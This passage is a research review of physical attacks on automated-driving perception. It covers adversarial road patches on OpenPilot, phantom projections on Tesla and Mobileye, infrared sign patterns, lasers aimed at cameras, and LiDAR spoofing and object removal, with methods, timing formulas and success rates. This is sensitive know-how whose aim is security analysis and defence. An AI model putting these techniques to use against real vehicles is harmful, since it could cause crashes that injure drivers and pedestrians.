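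The faintest of three versions of the pattern succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average. The two more visible versions succeeded every time, in 0.887 and 0.886 seconds. They were barely faster, so the limit on steering probably determined how long the attack took. Even with the most visible version, fewer than a quarter of the drivers in an online survey said they would take over before it took effect.

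A printed patch could still fail because of its colours or the lighting. To test this, the team printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera device at them. The software requested 24.5° of steering to the left with the patch and 0.9° to the right without it. The leftward command stayed above 20° under 12 lighting conditions from 15 to 1,210 lux. That range runs from dusk to an overcast midday, well below bright sunlight, which exceeds 100,000 lux. The camera was stationary, so the test measured individual steering commands rather than a complete departure from the lane.

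The team then ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator, with a concrete barrier beside the lane on a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. The car hit the barrier or the truck in every run with the patch, from 18 starting positions in each setting. Without the patch, it never strayed more than about 2 cm. The simulated patch was 70 m long, though, roughly twice as long as the longest one in the video test.

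### Why the Camry's safety systems did not prevent the collisions

The simulator did not include the other safety features of a modern car. To test those, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and placed cardboard boxes just outside its lane on a rarely used dead-end road. They replaced the lane network's output with a sequence of false detections recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. At about 28 mph, the car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five with its side. It did not touch anything in ten runs without the false detections.

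| System | Behaviour in the ten attacked runs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning | Silent throughout | Used the same false lane detections as the steering |
| Adaptive cruise control | Took no action | Detected no car ahead to follow |
| Forward-collision warning | Sounded in five runs | Came 0.46 seconds before impact on average |
| Automatic emergency braking | Never braked | May act only when a collision is extremely likely |

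A lane-departure warning compares the car's position with the detected lane lines. If an attack makes the detected lines bend left and the car follows them, the car stays centred in the false lane while leaving the real one. The warning then fails along with the steering, whatever the alert threshold. It can catch the error only if it also uses evidence that the attack has not altered.

The Camry's own collision warning did not depend on OpenPilot's lane detection, but it came too late. The boxes stood outside the lane, so the car was not heading for them until it had begun to swerve, which probably left the warning system little time to detect the danger. At 28 mph the car covers less than 6 m in 0.46 seconds but needs about 13 m to stop, even braking hard at 6 m/s². A driver who braked the instant the warning sounded would still have hit the boxes, though more slowly.

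According to the Camry's manual, automatic braking activates only when a collision is extremely likely, which the researchers identified as a possible reason it did not activate. This limit prevents sudden stops for harmless objects. A forward-facing system may also have had little to detect because the collisions were with the side of the car. Automatic braking could respond differently to a truck in the car's path, so the ten failures do not give a general failure rate.

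Because the team injected the false detections, the ten collisions show what happens after an attack has fooled the network, but not how often a real patch would fool it. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) also injects errors at the network's output, and points out that only some patches cause a misprediction that leads to unsafe driving. Multiplying the success rates of Sato's separate tests would not show how often this happens, because the tests used different patches, speeds and versions of OpenPilot.

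No car in the study drove over a full-size patch, because the researchers had no private test site and OpenPilot would not engage in the Camry below 28 mph. They tested only OpenPilot, mainly a version from December 2019. Patches designed separately for each of three OpenPilot lane networks succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios, but a patch designed for one network worked on another only 63% of the time on average. All three networks came from the same developer, and a carmaker's closed system could differ more.

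Sato and Chen (2021) tested four major types of lane detector in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* and found that the usual accuracy scores did not reflect how well the detectors resisted attacks in driving. A newer network may therefore score higher on ordinary roads without being harder to mislead.

### Networks that plan the route or steering directly

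End-to-end driving models turn camera images into steering commands or a planned path without a separate lane-detection step, so an attacker can target the car's movement directly. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted one or two black lines on a simulated road and searched for the positions and angles that most changed the steering (*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*). One of their objectives was the sum of the steering angles over every frame in which the lines were visible, so lasting errors scored higher than brief ones.

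The lines on the road could make the car leave its lane or crash, though a person would probably take them for skid marks. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt and straight driving the hardest. Some patterns made the car turn left when its route went right. The network's internal activity suggested that it responded to the lines partly as if they were a kerb or barrier of the kind common in left turns.

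Tests on newer models give mixed results. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked planners that generate possible paths and score them. In one recorded drive, patches mainly caused predicted frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. Across a larger set of recordings, patches lowered the driving score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%. The same planner did much worse when the attacker could alter the image digitally, so it is not robust to attacks in general.

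An attacker can also sustain the error with a moving screen. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker's car drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. A rear camera tracks how the victim responds, and software changes the displayed pattern to adjust the victim's course. The attacker can therefore react to the victim's drift instead of predicting it, as Sato's team had to.

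Sun's team tested the attack in a simulator on two models that plan a path from camera images and navigation data. Each model drove 39 routes and ended 34 of them within 6 m of a destination the attacker had chosen. Across both models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three. The researchers blame most failures on simulator crashes, traffic lights and narrow roads. In separate tests on one route, heavy rain and glare from a low sun weakened the attack.

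The hijacked car drove about as smoothly as it did when deliberately sent along the same route. It ran no red lights, but at two of five stop signs it failed to make a required second stop. There would be no sudden swerve like the Camry's to alert a passenger. However, someone who knew the way would have much longer than a second to notice a wrong turn, and software could also detect it by comparing the car's position with its planned route.

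In the physical version of this test, a small model car was instructed to go straight while following another indoors. The car in front had a phone screen on its back. In one setting, the following car's steering averaged 20.5° to the left when the phone displayed the left-turn pattern, 13.1° to the right with the right-turn pattern, and 1.4° to the right with no pattern. The patterns therefore worked through a real camera, but the experiment did not test whether they could redirect a full-size car through traffic.

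## Projected images and light aimed at cameras

An attacker who uses light instead of stickers or paint can switch the attack on for one car and leave no evidence behind. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tried this on a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630 camera unit, which warns the driver but does not control the car. Both reacted to phantoms, projected or displayed images that a system treats as real objects. Other attacks use light that people cannot see, or lights so ordinary that few drivers would suspect them.

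### Phantom pedestrians and half-second signs

In one test, the team projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its dashboard and braked to 14 mph. In another test, with newer Tesla hardware, the team used a television screen in place of a digital billboard and showed a stop sign for half a second in the corner of an advertisement. The car stopped in the middle of the road. The team presented both tests as demonstrations, so the results do not show how often such an attack would succeed.

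To find the shortest effective display, the team showed the Tesla a stop sign on a nearby screen for different lengths of time. The Tesla detected every sign shown for more than about 0.42 seconds. According to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article on Ben-Gurion University's website, the Mobileye needed only an eighth of a second. Nassi and colleagues' project page gives an eighth of a second for the Tesla billboard test too, which conflicts with the half-second in other accounts. For reliable detection, 0.42 seconds is the safer figure, though shorter flashes may sometimes work.

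Tracking could explain why very short flashes fail. With the Apollo settings described earlier, an object must last about 0.2 seconds to register. Tesla and Mobileye do not publish their tracking rules. But a phantom is an appearing attack, so a car that stores signs could keep responding after the image disappears.

An earlier study, *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019), tested which projected signs the Mobileye would recognise. The Mobileye recognised speed-limit signs in the wrong colours, including black and white, but none of the seven signs with altered outlines. It also converted some limits that no real sign carries into plausible ones, displaying 88 as 80 and 180 as 110. During a drive through a city, a projected sign made it display 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 30 km/h.

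These results fit the researchers' explanation that a flat image can pass as an object because a detector learns the shapes, edges and colours of real objects from its training pictures. If those pictures include no projections labelled as false, the detector never learns to reject a projected pedestrian for lacking depth.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected no object where the camera detected a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for an obstacle even if only the camera detects it. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor would keep the car from reacting to many phantoms, but Ben Nassi told Wired that a car with this rule would probably have some accidents, because it would also ignore real hazards that one sensor had missed.

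Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, objected in the same article that these attacks would fail against cars with LiDAR. The team had not tested any such cars. His argument is convincing for a phantom pedestrian, which has no body to reflect laser pulses, but less so for a sign on a billboard. LiDAR would detect the solid panel but not whether the stop sign on it applied. The panel need not be electronic, since *bAdvertisement* (2022) showed that the Mobileye 630 PRO also treated a traffic sign inside a printed advertisement as real.

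Daylight is the main limit on projection. The 2019 study, which included 20 drives in every hour of the day, found that projected signs could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night. The Mobileye detected them from only about 5 to 16 m away, depending on their size. Brick walls and leaves distort a projected image, and the car's own headlights can wash it out. A billboard produces its own light, so it depends less on darkness, but an attacker must first gain control of it.

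### Infrared patterns on signs

Digital camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, whose wavelength is slightly too long for the human eye to see. A filter can block this light, but many carmakers leave the filter out because it weakens the image in poor light and makes lane markings harder to detect, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. Infrared light on a sign can therefore change the sign's colours in the camera image while the sign looks normal to the driver.

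The researchers lit a traffic sign with infrared light and kept that light off a pattern of small squares. In the camera image, the lit parts changed colour while the squares did not. To design the pattern, they first simulated the colour change. If *V*ᵣ is a pixel's normal red value and *V*꜀ its normal value in colour channel *c*, the infrared light changes the latter to

*V*꜀ + ρ꜀*V*ᵣ

The team estimated the factor ρ꜀ from photographs. It is largest for red and shrinks as the surrounding light gets brighter. A search program then moved squares at random and kept each change that brought the classifier closer to the wrong answer. This black-box method needs the classifier's output scores. For the physical tests, the program averaged over simulated distances, angles and brightness levels, as Eykholt and colleagues had done for stickers.

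In simulation, success depended heavily on the surrounding light:

| Light on the sign | Stop sign read as a speed limit, German-sign classifier | Stop sign read as a speed limit, American-sign classifier | Sign hidden from YOLO v8 | Sign hidden from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 69.2% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 lux | 15.1% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 91.9% |
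| 5,000 lux | 1.3% | 25.8% | 84.5% | 56.3% |

Bright sunlight is at least 20 times stronger than the brightest condition in the table. Hiding a sign was easier than turning a stop sign into a speed limit sign, and it still worked in brighter light.

The team then tested ten patterns for each kind of attack on real signs in a parking lot, with about 1,000 lux on the sign. All ten patterns meant to make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit worked, as did eight of the ten meant to make it read a higher speed limit. When the team drove a camera past the signs at 30 km/h, the classifier read the stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5% of frames, and in the hiding test the detector missed the sign in 85.7% of frames.

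The camera's position also mattered. Patterns meant to raise the speed limit worked in only half of the tests from one close, oblique position. From farther away, reflections of the infrared light weakened some patterns. Headlights made no significant difference at distances of 4 to 9 m, partly because regulations limit how much light they can cast at the height of a traffic sign.

These are strong results for a physical attack, but the team ran the research models on images from separately bought cameras without infrared filters, and did not test a production car. At a hiding rate of 85.7%, the detector still finds the sign in about one frame in seven, which may be enough for a car that stores the signs it detects. An attacker also wouldn't normally have the target's output scores, but the patterns transferred fairly well between research models. In simulated near-darkness, patterns designed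 on one classifier changed another's output in 56% to 77% of cases.

### Light aimed at the lens

Many cameras have a rolling shutter, meaning the sensor exposes and reads its image row by row. A flash much shorter than the time needed to read the image brightens only some rows, so it appears as a horizontal stripe. If each row starts its exposure a time *r* after the row above, a flash of length *f* affects about (*f* + *e*)/*r* rows, where *e* is the exposure time of each row.

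Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows and starts exposing a new one every 0.03 milliseconds. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, a 2-millisecond flash affects about 100 rows. With a night-time exposure of 20 milliseconds, the same flash affects more than 700. A narrow stripe is easier to produce in daylight, when exposures are short, but the flash then has to outshine a brighter scene. The flashes also have to be synchronized with the camera, or the stripe will drift up or down between frames.

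*Rolling Colors* (Yan and colleagues, 2022) used a laser in this way to lay a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the camera image. The stripe could make recognition software read a red light as green, or a green light as red. A person looking at the traffic light would still see its true colour, because the laser changed only the camera's image. A light that flickers hundreds of times a second also looks steady to the eye.

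Keeping a beam on a small lens in a moving car is difficult. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by fixing a transparent display in front of the camera. A second sensor identifies the sign ahead, and the display adds a pattern that makes the software misread it. The attacker can use a different pattern for each sign without touching any of them. However, the attacker needs access to the car, and the device remains there as evidence. A driver would see an unaltered road but might notice the device when walking up to the car.

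Simply blinding the camera requires a less precise pattern of light, but the beam still has to hit the lens. Han and colleagues note that automated vehicles often have software that detects an obstructed camera and switches off functions such as automatic steering.

### Flashing emergency lights

Bright light can disrupt detection even when nobody intends it to. Some of it scatters inside the lens and spreads a coloured haze, known as lens flare, over other parts of the image. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied flare from the flashing lights on police cars, ambulances and fire engines, in response to 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles.

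Researchers fitted a car with red and blue emergency lights, filmed it through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, and ran the video through four public detectors. The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, falling below 0.4 on three of the four detectors. In a pair of frames from another recording, one detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

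To check that the flashing caused these swings, the team measured one lamp with a light sensor. Both the lamp's brightness and the detectors' confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second. The type of lamp made a large difference. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN found the car in about 90% of frames even at a confidence threshold of 0.9, but with red and blue lights, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames.

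A tracker should be able to bridge short gaps between detections. At 1.3 flashes and 20 frames a second, a car that goes undetected for a fifth of each flash cycle is missed for about three frames in a row, and the stricter Apollo setting drops an object only after six. If the car goes undetected for half of each cycle, the gap is nearly eight frames, long enough for that setting to drop it. The three common trackers that Feldman's team tested did not make up for the lost detections, but this result may not hold for every vehicle because it should depend on how long a tracker keeps an undetected object.

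Darkness made the effect much worse. The team filmed a car from 5 m away at intervals as daylight faded. With the emergency lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the dark. With the lights off, confidence stayed high for all four detectors even in the dark.

An attacker could buy similar lights and switch them on near a target. The study does not establish that flare caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues used Tesla's camera but had no access to its detector, and they report that investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause of the crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights in certain circumstances. That supports a link between the lights and some failures on the road, but does not show that flare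 caused them.

### Patterns that delay perception or distort distance

Perception can also fail by producing results too late. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used projected patterns to make a detector report large numbers of nonexistent objects, which the software then spent time processing.

The delay comes from two steps. A detector usually proposes several boxes for each object, so the software compares the boxes to remove duplicates, which can take work proportional to *N*² for *N* boxes. The tracker then matches *K* new detections with the *M* objects it is already tracking, which can take work proportional to *KM*². If the attack makes both *K* and *M* ten times larger, matching may take up to 1,000 times as long.

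Detectors normally cap the number of objects they report, which limits *K* but not *M*. The attack therefore tries to fill the tracker with brief detections that it keeps holding after they vanish. Most of these objects never reach the output, so a dashboard display would not necessarily fill up with nonexistent cars.

In physical tests with several perception systems and three sets of hardware, the attack caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 34 m in that time, more than the 26 m it needs for a gentle stop. In driving simulators, the attack caused collisions or missed stop signs in 97% of tests on average, while earlier delay attacks caused none.

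Ma and colleagues assumed white-box access to the detector, which is unlikely for a closed commercial system. The attack also needs suitable surfaces within the camera's view. Unlike a false detection, a delay of 2.5 seconds is easy for software to measure, so a car could be designed to slow down or alert its driver when one occurs.

Another kind of pattern affects cars that estimate distance with a pair of cameras. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, or disparity, is larger for nearby objects. The distance is *Z* = *FB*/*d*, where *F* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the space between the cameras and *d* the disparity in pixels. To find *d*, the software has to match each point in one image with the same point in the other. If the pattern consists of identical stripes, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour.

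In a made-up example, two cameras are 0.3 m apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a car 15 m ahead has a disparity of 20 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a mismatch by one stripe changes the disparity to 25 or 15 pixels, and the estimated distance to 12 or 20 m. The first error could make the following car brake for no reason, and the second could make it brake too late.

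The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of the vehicle then appeared closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough. Rampazzi pointed out that a striped fence, for example, can cause the same error without an attacker. The announcement gives no success rates. A car that also measures distance with radar or LiDAR would have a way to detect the mistake.

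### What a driver would see

These attacks differ widely in how much of the cause is visible from the driver's seat.

| Attack | Driver's view | Likely error by the car |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or lane lines projected on the road | A flat, odd-looking image | Brakes or swerves |
| Stop sign flashed on a billboard | A half-second flash, easily missed | Stops suddenly |
| Infrared pattern on a sign | A normal sign | Misses or misreads the sign |
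| Laser timed to the camera's rows | A traffic light in its true colour | Misreads the light |
| Display over the lens | Normal signs | Misreads the signs |
| Emergency lights at night | Bright flashing lights | Fails to detect the vehicle |
| Projection that overloads the software | Strange patterns on nearby surfaces | Reacts late |
| Repeated pattern on the car ahead | Stripes or a checkerboard | Brakes too early or too late |

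An attentive driver has the best chance against visible projections. According to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article on Ben-Gurion University's website, most of the projected images would not fool a typical person. The article describes a demonstration in which a Model X swerved to follow projected lane lines until its owner braked and took control. The owner was taking part in a test and had reason to expect trouble, so this quick response is weak evidence of how drivers would react on an ordinary journey.

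The billboard attack is harder to judge. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Wired that "the driver won't even notice at all", but this depends on the driver looking elsewhere, because people can recognise a picture in much less than half a second if they are looking at it. The team wrote software to find the parts of an advertisement least likely to attract attention. A driver who looks up when the car brakes may see only an ordinary advertisement and an empty road, with no way to tell whether the car made a mistake or reacted to a real hazard that has since moved.

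## False and missing objects in LiDAR

A LiDAR can reveal that a projected pedestrian is only an image, but a basic LiDAR treats any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives at the right moment as its own reflection. Researchers have used this weakness to add fake cars to the sensor's data and remove real pedestrians from it. Newer sensors make fake cars much harder to add, but attackers can still remove real objects.

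### Distance from delay

In the time *t* between a pulse and its reflection, the light travels to the object and back, so it covers twice the distance *d*. If *c* is the speed of light, 2*d* = *ct*, and therefore

*d* = *ct*/2

Light travels about 0.3 m in a nanosecond. If a return arrives 100 nanoseconds later, the light appears to have travelled an extra 30 m out and back, so the object appears 15 m farther away. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam sensor that early studies relied on, accepts returns for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, which corresponds to a range of 100 m.

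Suppose an attacker's device at distance *D* detects a pulse, waits for a time *w* and fires one back. The false return arrives 2*D*/*c* + *w* after the LiDAR fired, so the false point appears at a distance of

*D* + *cw*/2

In the earliest attacks, the device sent a false return only after detecting a LiDAR pulse, so the false point could not appear closer than the device. Later researchers overcame this limit by using the fixed firing sequence of older LiDARs. An attacker who detects one pulse can predict when the next ones will come and time a false return for a pulse that the LiDAR has not yet fired. Timing also sets the direction of the false point, because the sensor records each return as coming from wherever it has just aimed.

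### From false points to a false car

Perception software does not necessarily detect a cluster of false points as an object. Cao and colleagues wanted Baidu Apollo to detect an obstacle about 5 m in front of the car. In indoor tests on a VLP-16 LiDAR, they could create about 100 false points, 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8°, which is only 0.7 m wide at 5 m. The back of a real car at that distance takes up about 20°. They added the points to recorded road data and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. They tried the points as recorded, at 100 angles around the car and in 100 random shapes, but Apollo never detected them as an obstacle.

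They then searched for an arrangement that would fool the detector, using full knowledge of how it worked. Apollo divides the area around the car into a flat grid and summarises the points in each cell, for example by their number and average height. For each cell, a neural network outputs the probability *O* that the cell belongs to an obstacle and a confidence score *P* for the detection. The search adjusted the position and height of the false points to minimise

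Σ (1 − *PO*)*M*

The sum covers every cell, and the weight *M* is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle to appear. A lower sum means higher values of *P* and *O* at that spot.

An ordinary search often got stuck on poor arrangements of the false points. Starting it from many different positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%, and with 60 false points the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. The same points also worked in more than 75% of cases, on average, over the next 15 frames, or about 1.5 seconds, which is long enough for a tracker to register the false object.

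Apollo classified every successful false obstacle as a vehicle, although a real vehicle nearby can return as many as a thousand points. This happened partly because the flat grid loses much of the height information, so Apollo grouped reflections from the road surface with the false points. In one case, it turned 20 false points into an obstacle containing 283 points.

In Apollo's simulator, the false vehicle made a car drop from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. That is a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually achieve even on dry asphalt. The simulator had no physics engine and moved the car exactly as the planner decided, so the test shows that the planner decided to stop, but not how abruptly a real car would stop. In another simulation, a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green because Apollo needed 15 m of clear space to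 steer around a stationary obstacle, and the false one was too close.

Cao and colleagues produced the false points indoors on a VLP-16, and their road data was 300 frames from a 64-beam LiDAR in Sunnyvale, California. They did not test the attack on a moving car, and they acknowledged that they had not shown that anyone could aim a laser precisely enough at one.

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Jiachen Sun's team removed the need for an attacker to know how the detector works internally. Their attack relies on how the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. If a car returns 1,000 points at 7 m, it returns only about 30 at 40 m, and fewer still if another vehicle partly blocks the view. A detector has to accept such sparse patterns as cars, or it would miss distant and partly hidden ones. The team found that detectors also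 accepted these patterns directly in front of the vehicle, where a real car would return far more points.

An attacker can therefore imitate a distant or hidden car and place the imitation nearby, without knowing how the detector works. The team assumed an attacker could create up to 200 false points, based on what a laser could do to a VLP-16, and added such points to recorded road data. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average against Apollo and two research detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. Again, it was not tested on a moving vehicle. A real car at that distance would block the laser beams that reach the road behind the false one, and software can check for this inconsistency.

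### How real objects disappear

To hide an object, the attacker has to stop the sensor from recording the object's returns. Sara Rampazzi explained one way to do this in Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability*. LiDARs in automated vehicles usually prioritize the first or strongest return from each pulse and filter out any that come back too soon.

If a pedestrian is 15 m ahead, the real return takes 100 nanoseconds. A stronger false return arrives after only 3 nanoseconds, which corresponds to an object 0.45 m away. The sensor keeps the false return and drops the real one. A filter then removes the false return because it is too close, leaving no point in that direction. Gaps are common in LiDAR data because open sky also returns no light, so the software may not report a fault.

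Yulong Cao, who led the 2019 study, and colleagues tested this method in *You Can't See Me* (2022). In one test, they mounted a VLP-16 LiDAR on a parked Jeep and aimed a laser at it from 8 m away while a pedestrian walked in front of the car. They fed the car's data to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. They also tested Apollo and PointPillars, and put the LiDAR on a moving robot and a moving car, using a basic tracking system to keep the laser aimed at it. In the moving tests, the laser removed 90% of an object's points 92.7% of the time.

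That figure describes the sensor data, not collisions. A close object that normally returns 1,000 points would keep 100, which might still be enough for a detector, but a distant pedestrian could be left with only two or three. The evidence about driving comes from simulation, in which a car kept accelerating towards a pedestrian it no longer detected.

### What newer LiDARs prevent

Attackers need to predict when the LiDAR will fire, both to create false objects of their choosing and to remove real ones in this way. In 2019 Cao and colleagues suggested making the pulses unpredictable, and some newer sensors do this. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes two such features when it discusses a study that Takami Sato's group presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. The group measured attacks on nine older and newer LiDAR models.

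A sensor with timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses. If the attacker's prediction of a pulse's timing is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the false point is off by 15 m. When the error changes with every pulse, points meant to form the back of a car scatter in front of and behind the intended position. The removal method has the same problem, because its false returns no longer arrive within the few nanoseconds that the filter discards.

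Pulse fingerprinting gives the emitted light a recognisable pattern, such as a particular gap between two pulses, and the receiver rejects light that does not match. An attacker has to reproduce the pattern as well as predict the timing. The two features make it hard to inject a chosen shape, which a convincing false car requires. The older success rates of 75% and 80% therefore do not apply to newer LiDARs with both features.

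Sato's group nevertheless found a way to remove objects without synchronising with the sensor. Their method, high-frequency removal, sends pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so false returns arrive after nearly every measurement. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that this swamps the real reflections and scatters the recorded points almost at random. A pedestrian's outline breaks up into noise. The attacker does not need to know when the next pulse will come, so randomising the LiDAR's pulse timing offers little protection.

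This attack should be easier to detect than the one that leaves a clean gap, because it corrupts a whole sector of the view. But detecting the interference does not recover the missing pedestrian. According to the same paper, the false points look statistically like real ones, and the corrupted point cloud holds almost no information for rebuilding the scene. The paper's proposed remedy uses the full light signal that reaches the receiver, before the sensor reduces it to points. A car without this remedy could still slow down or stop if it recognised the interference.

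Hiding a real object from a newer LiDAR is easier than creating a particular false one, because creating one takes precise control of many points, while hiding only takes enough disorder among them. For cars that store road signs, hiding is the harder attack.

### From the laboratory to 60 km/h

Outside a laboratory, aiming is the main difficulty because the target is far away and moving fast. A target 10 cm wide and 110 m away takes up only about 0.05° of the attacker's view, and its direction keeps changing as the car moves. Earlier demonstrations on moving vehicles had reached at most 5 km/h.

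Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, used a system that automatically finds a vehicle's LiDAR and keeps a laser aimed at it. They attacked a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and reached its LiDAR from as far away as 110 m. They also adapted high-frequency removal to work against LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting, using some knowledge of when the sensor scans each direction. At 60 km/h, the adapted attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was within about 20 m, which the team treated as its braking distance, though even hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 23 m from that speed.

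In a separate test, the team used Autoware self-driving software to control a small vehicle on a private road. The vehicle carried a VLP-32c LiDAR, from the same family as the VLP-16. The team limited the removal test to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities and ran the experiments only at night for safety. The high-speed test shows that an attacker can keep corrupting the LiDAR data from a fast-moving vehicle, and the slow test shows that corrupted data can mislead a complete driving system, but neither shows a self-driving car failing to stop at 60 km/h.

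| Study | Attack | Vehicle moving during the attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | False vehicle | No; indoor sensor tests combined with road recordings | About 75% success with 60 points |
| *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | False vehicle | No; false points added to road recordings | About 80% success on average |
| *You Can't See Me* | Removal | Yes, at low speed | 92.7% success in removing 90% of points |
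| Sato and colleagues | Removal | Yes, at 60 km/h | At least 96% success |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not show that removal is easier than injection. In the table, all the evidence from moving vehicles concerns missing objects. *Navigating Threats* also describes PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack whose equipment could inject thousands of points. Its tests included an attacker and a victim moving at similar speeds. The attack involved synchronising with the LiDAR's scan, which random timing is meant to prevent.

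### Attacks that survive a second sensor

A false car in the LiDAR data has no counterpart in the camera image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the earlier attacks could not disrupt systems that combined the two sensors, and presents a new attack that could.

A camera determines an object's direction fairly precisely but its distance only roughly. The object could be anywhere in a frustum, a widening wedge of space that extends from the camera through the box around the object in the image. False LiDAR points anywhere in the frustum can match the camera's detection. If a real car is 40 m ahead, false points at 20 m in the same direction could make it seem half as far away. The car is only about 2.6° wide at 40 m, well within the 8° that Cao and colleagues had covered with false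 points in 2019.

All eight perception algorithms in the study were vulnerable, including those that combined camera and LiDAR data. The attack needs a real object in the right direction, so it cannot place a car on an empty road. It also depends on injecting points at chosen distances, which newer LiDARs make difficult.

An attacker can make an object harder for both cameras and LiDAR to detect by changing its shape, without using a laser. The shape affects the object's shading and outline in the camera image as well as the positions of its LiDAR points. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao and eight co-authors computed shapes that a system combining both sensors failed to detect, with attack success rates above 90%. They 3D-printed some of the shapes to check that the effect persisted with real sensors. In a simulator, a car running an industry-grade driving system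 hit the object in every run.

The 100% collision rate comes only from simulation. Pulse timing and fingerprinting would not help against this attack, because the LiDAR receives genuine reflections of its own light. Radar might still detect the object, depending on its material and size. A driver would see a solid object in the road, perhaps oddly shaped, and would have good reason to expect the car to avoid it.

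### Mirrors and bent light

Mirrors can also cause LiDAR errors by redirecting the sensor's own pulses. If a pulse bounces off a mirror 10 m away and then hits a parked car 6 m from the mirror, the light travels 16 m each way. The LiDAR records a point 16 m away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be only empty road. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses so that none return.

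Yahia, Alla and colleagues studied both effects in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), using a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware. According to the abstract of the later version in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), a 0.18 m² mirror could produce a false object that the software classified as a vehicle with 74% confidence. The false objects triggered emergency braking. The mirror has to reflect something suitable from the right angle, but the attack needs no electronics or timing. Reflective surfaces can also cause the same error by accident.

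Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich introduced perspective-shift attacks in the best paper at the same conference. They covered sensors with direction-turning film, a transparent material that bends light by a fixed angle. On a LiDAR, the film bends both the outgoing pulse and its reflection. The time of flight, and so the measured distance, stays almost the same, but the sensor records the wrong direction.

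A 20° shift makes an object 20 m straight ahead appear about 6.8 m to the side, nearly two lane widths. A shifted car still looks like a car, which may explain why object detectors' confidence changed little. Lane detection suffered more, since the lane lines seem to lead off at an angle. LiDAR odometry, which estimates the vehicle's own movement by comparing successive scans, also suffered more. A vehicle driving straight ahead could seem to be sliding diagonally.

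The Munich team tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on an automated research vehicle. They found that a 20° shift could lead to dangerous manoeuvres such as entering the opposite lane. The practical risk is hard to estimate because the conference abstract doesn't report how often such manoeuvres occurred or how fast the vehicle was driving. Like the transparent display described earlier, the film has to be on the car itself, where an inspection could reveal it. However, Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that both sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape.

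### What the supervisor can see

Laser attacks on LiDAR do not change what a supervisor sees through the windscreen, because the pulses are infrared and the false points exist only in the car's data. The supervisor can notice the error only from the car's behaviour or from a display of the objects the car has detected.
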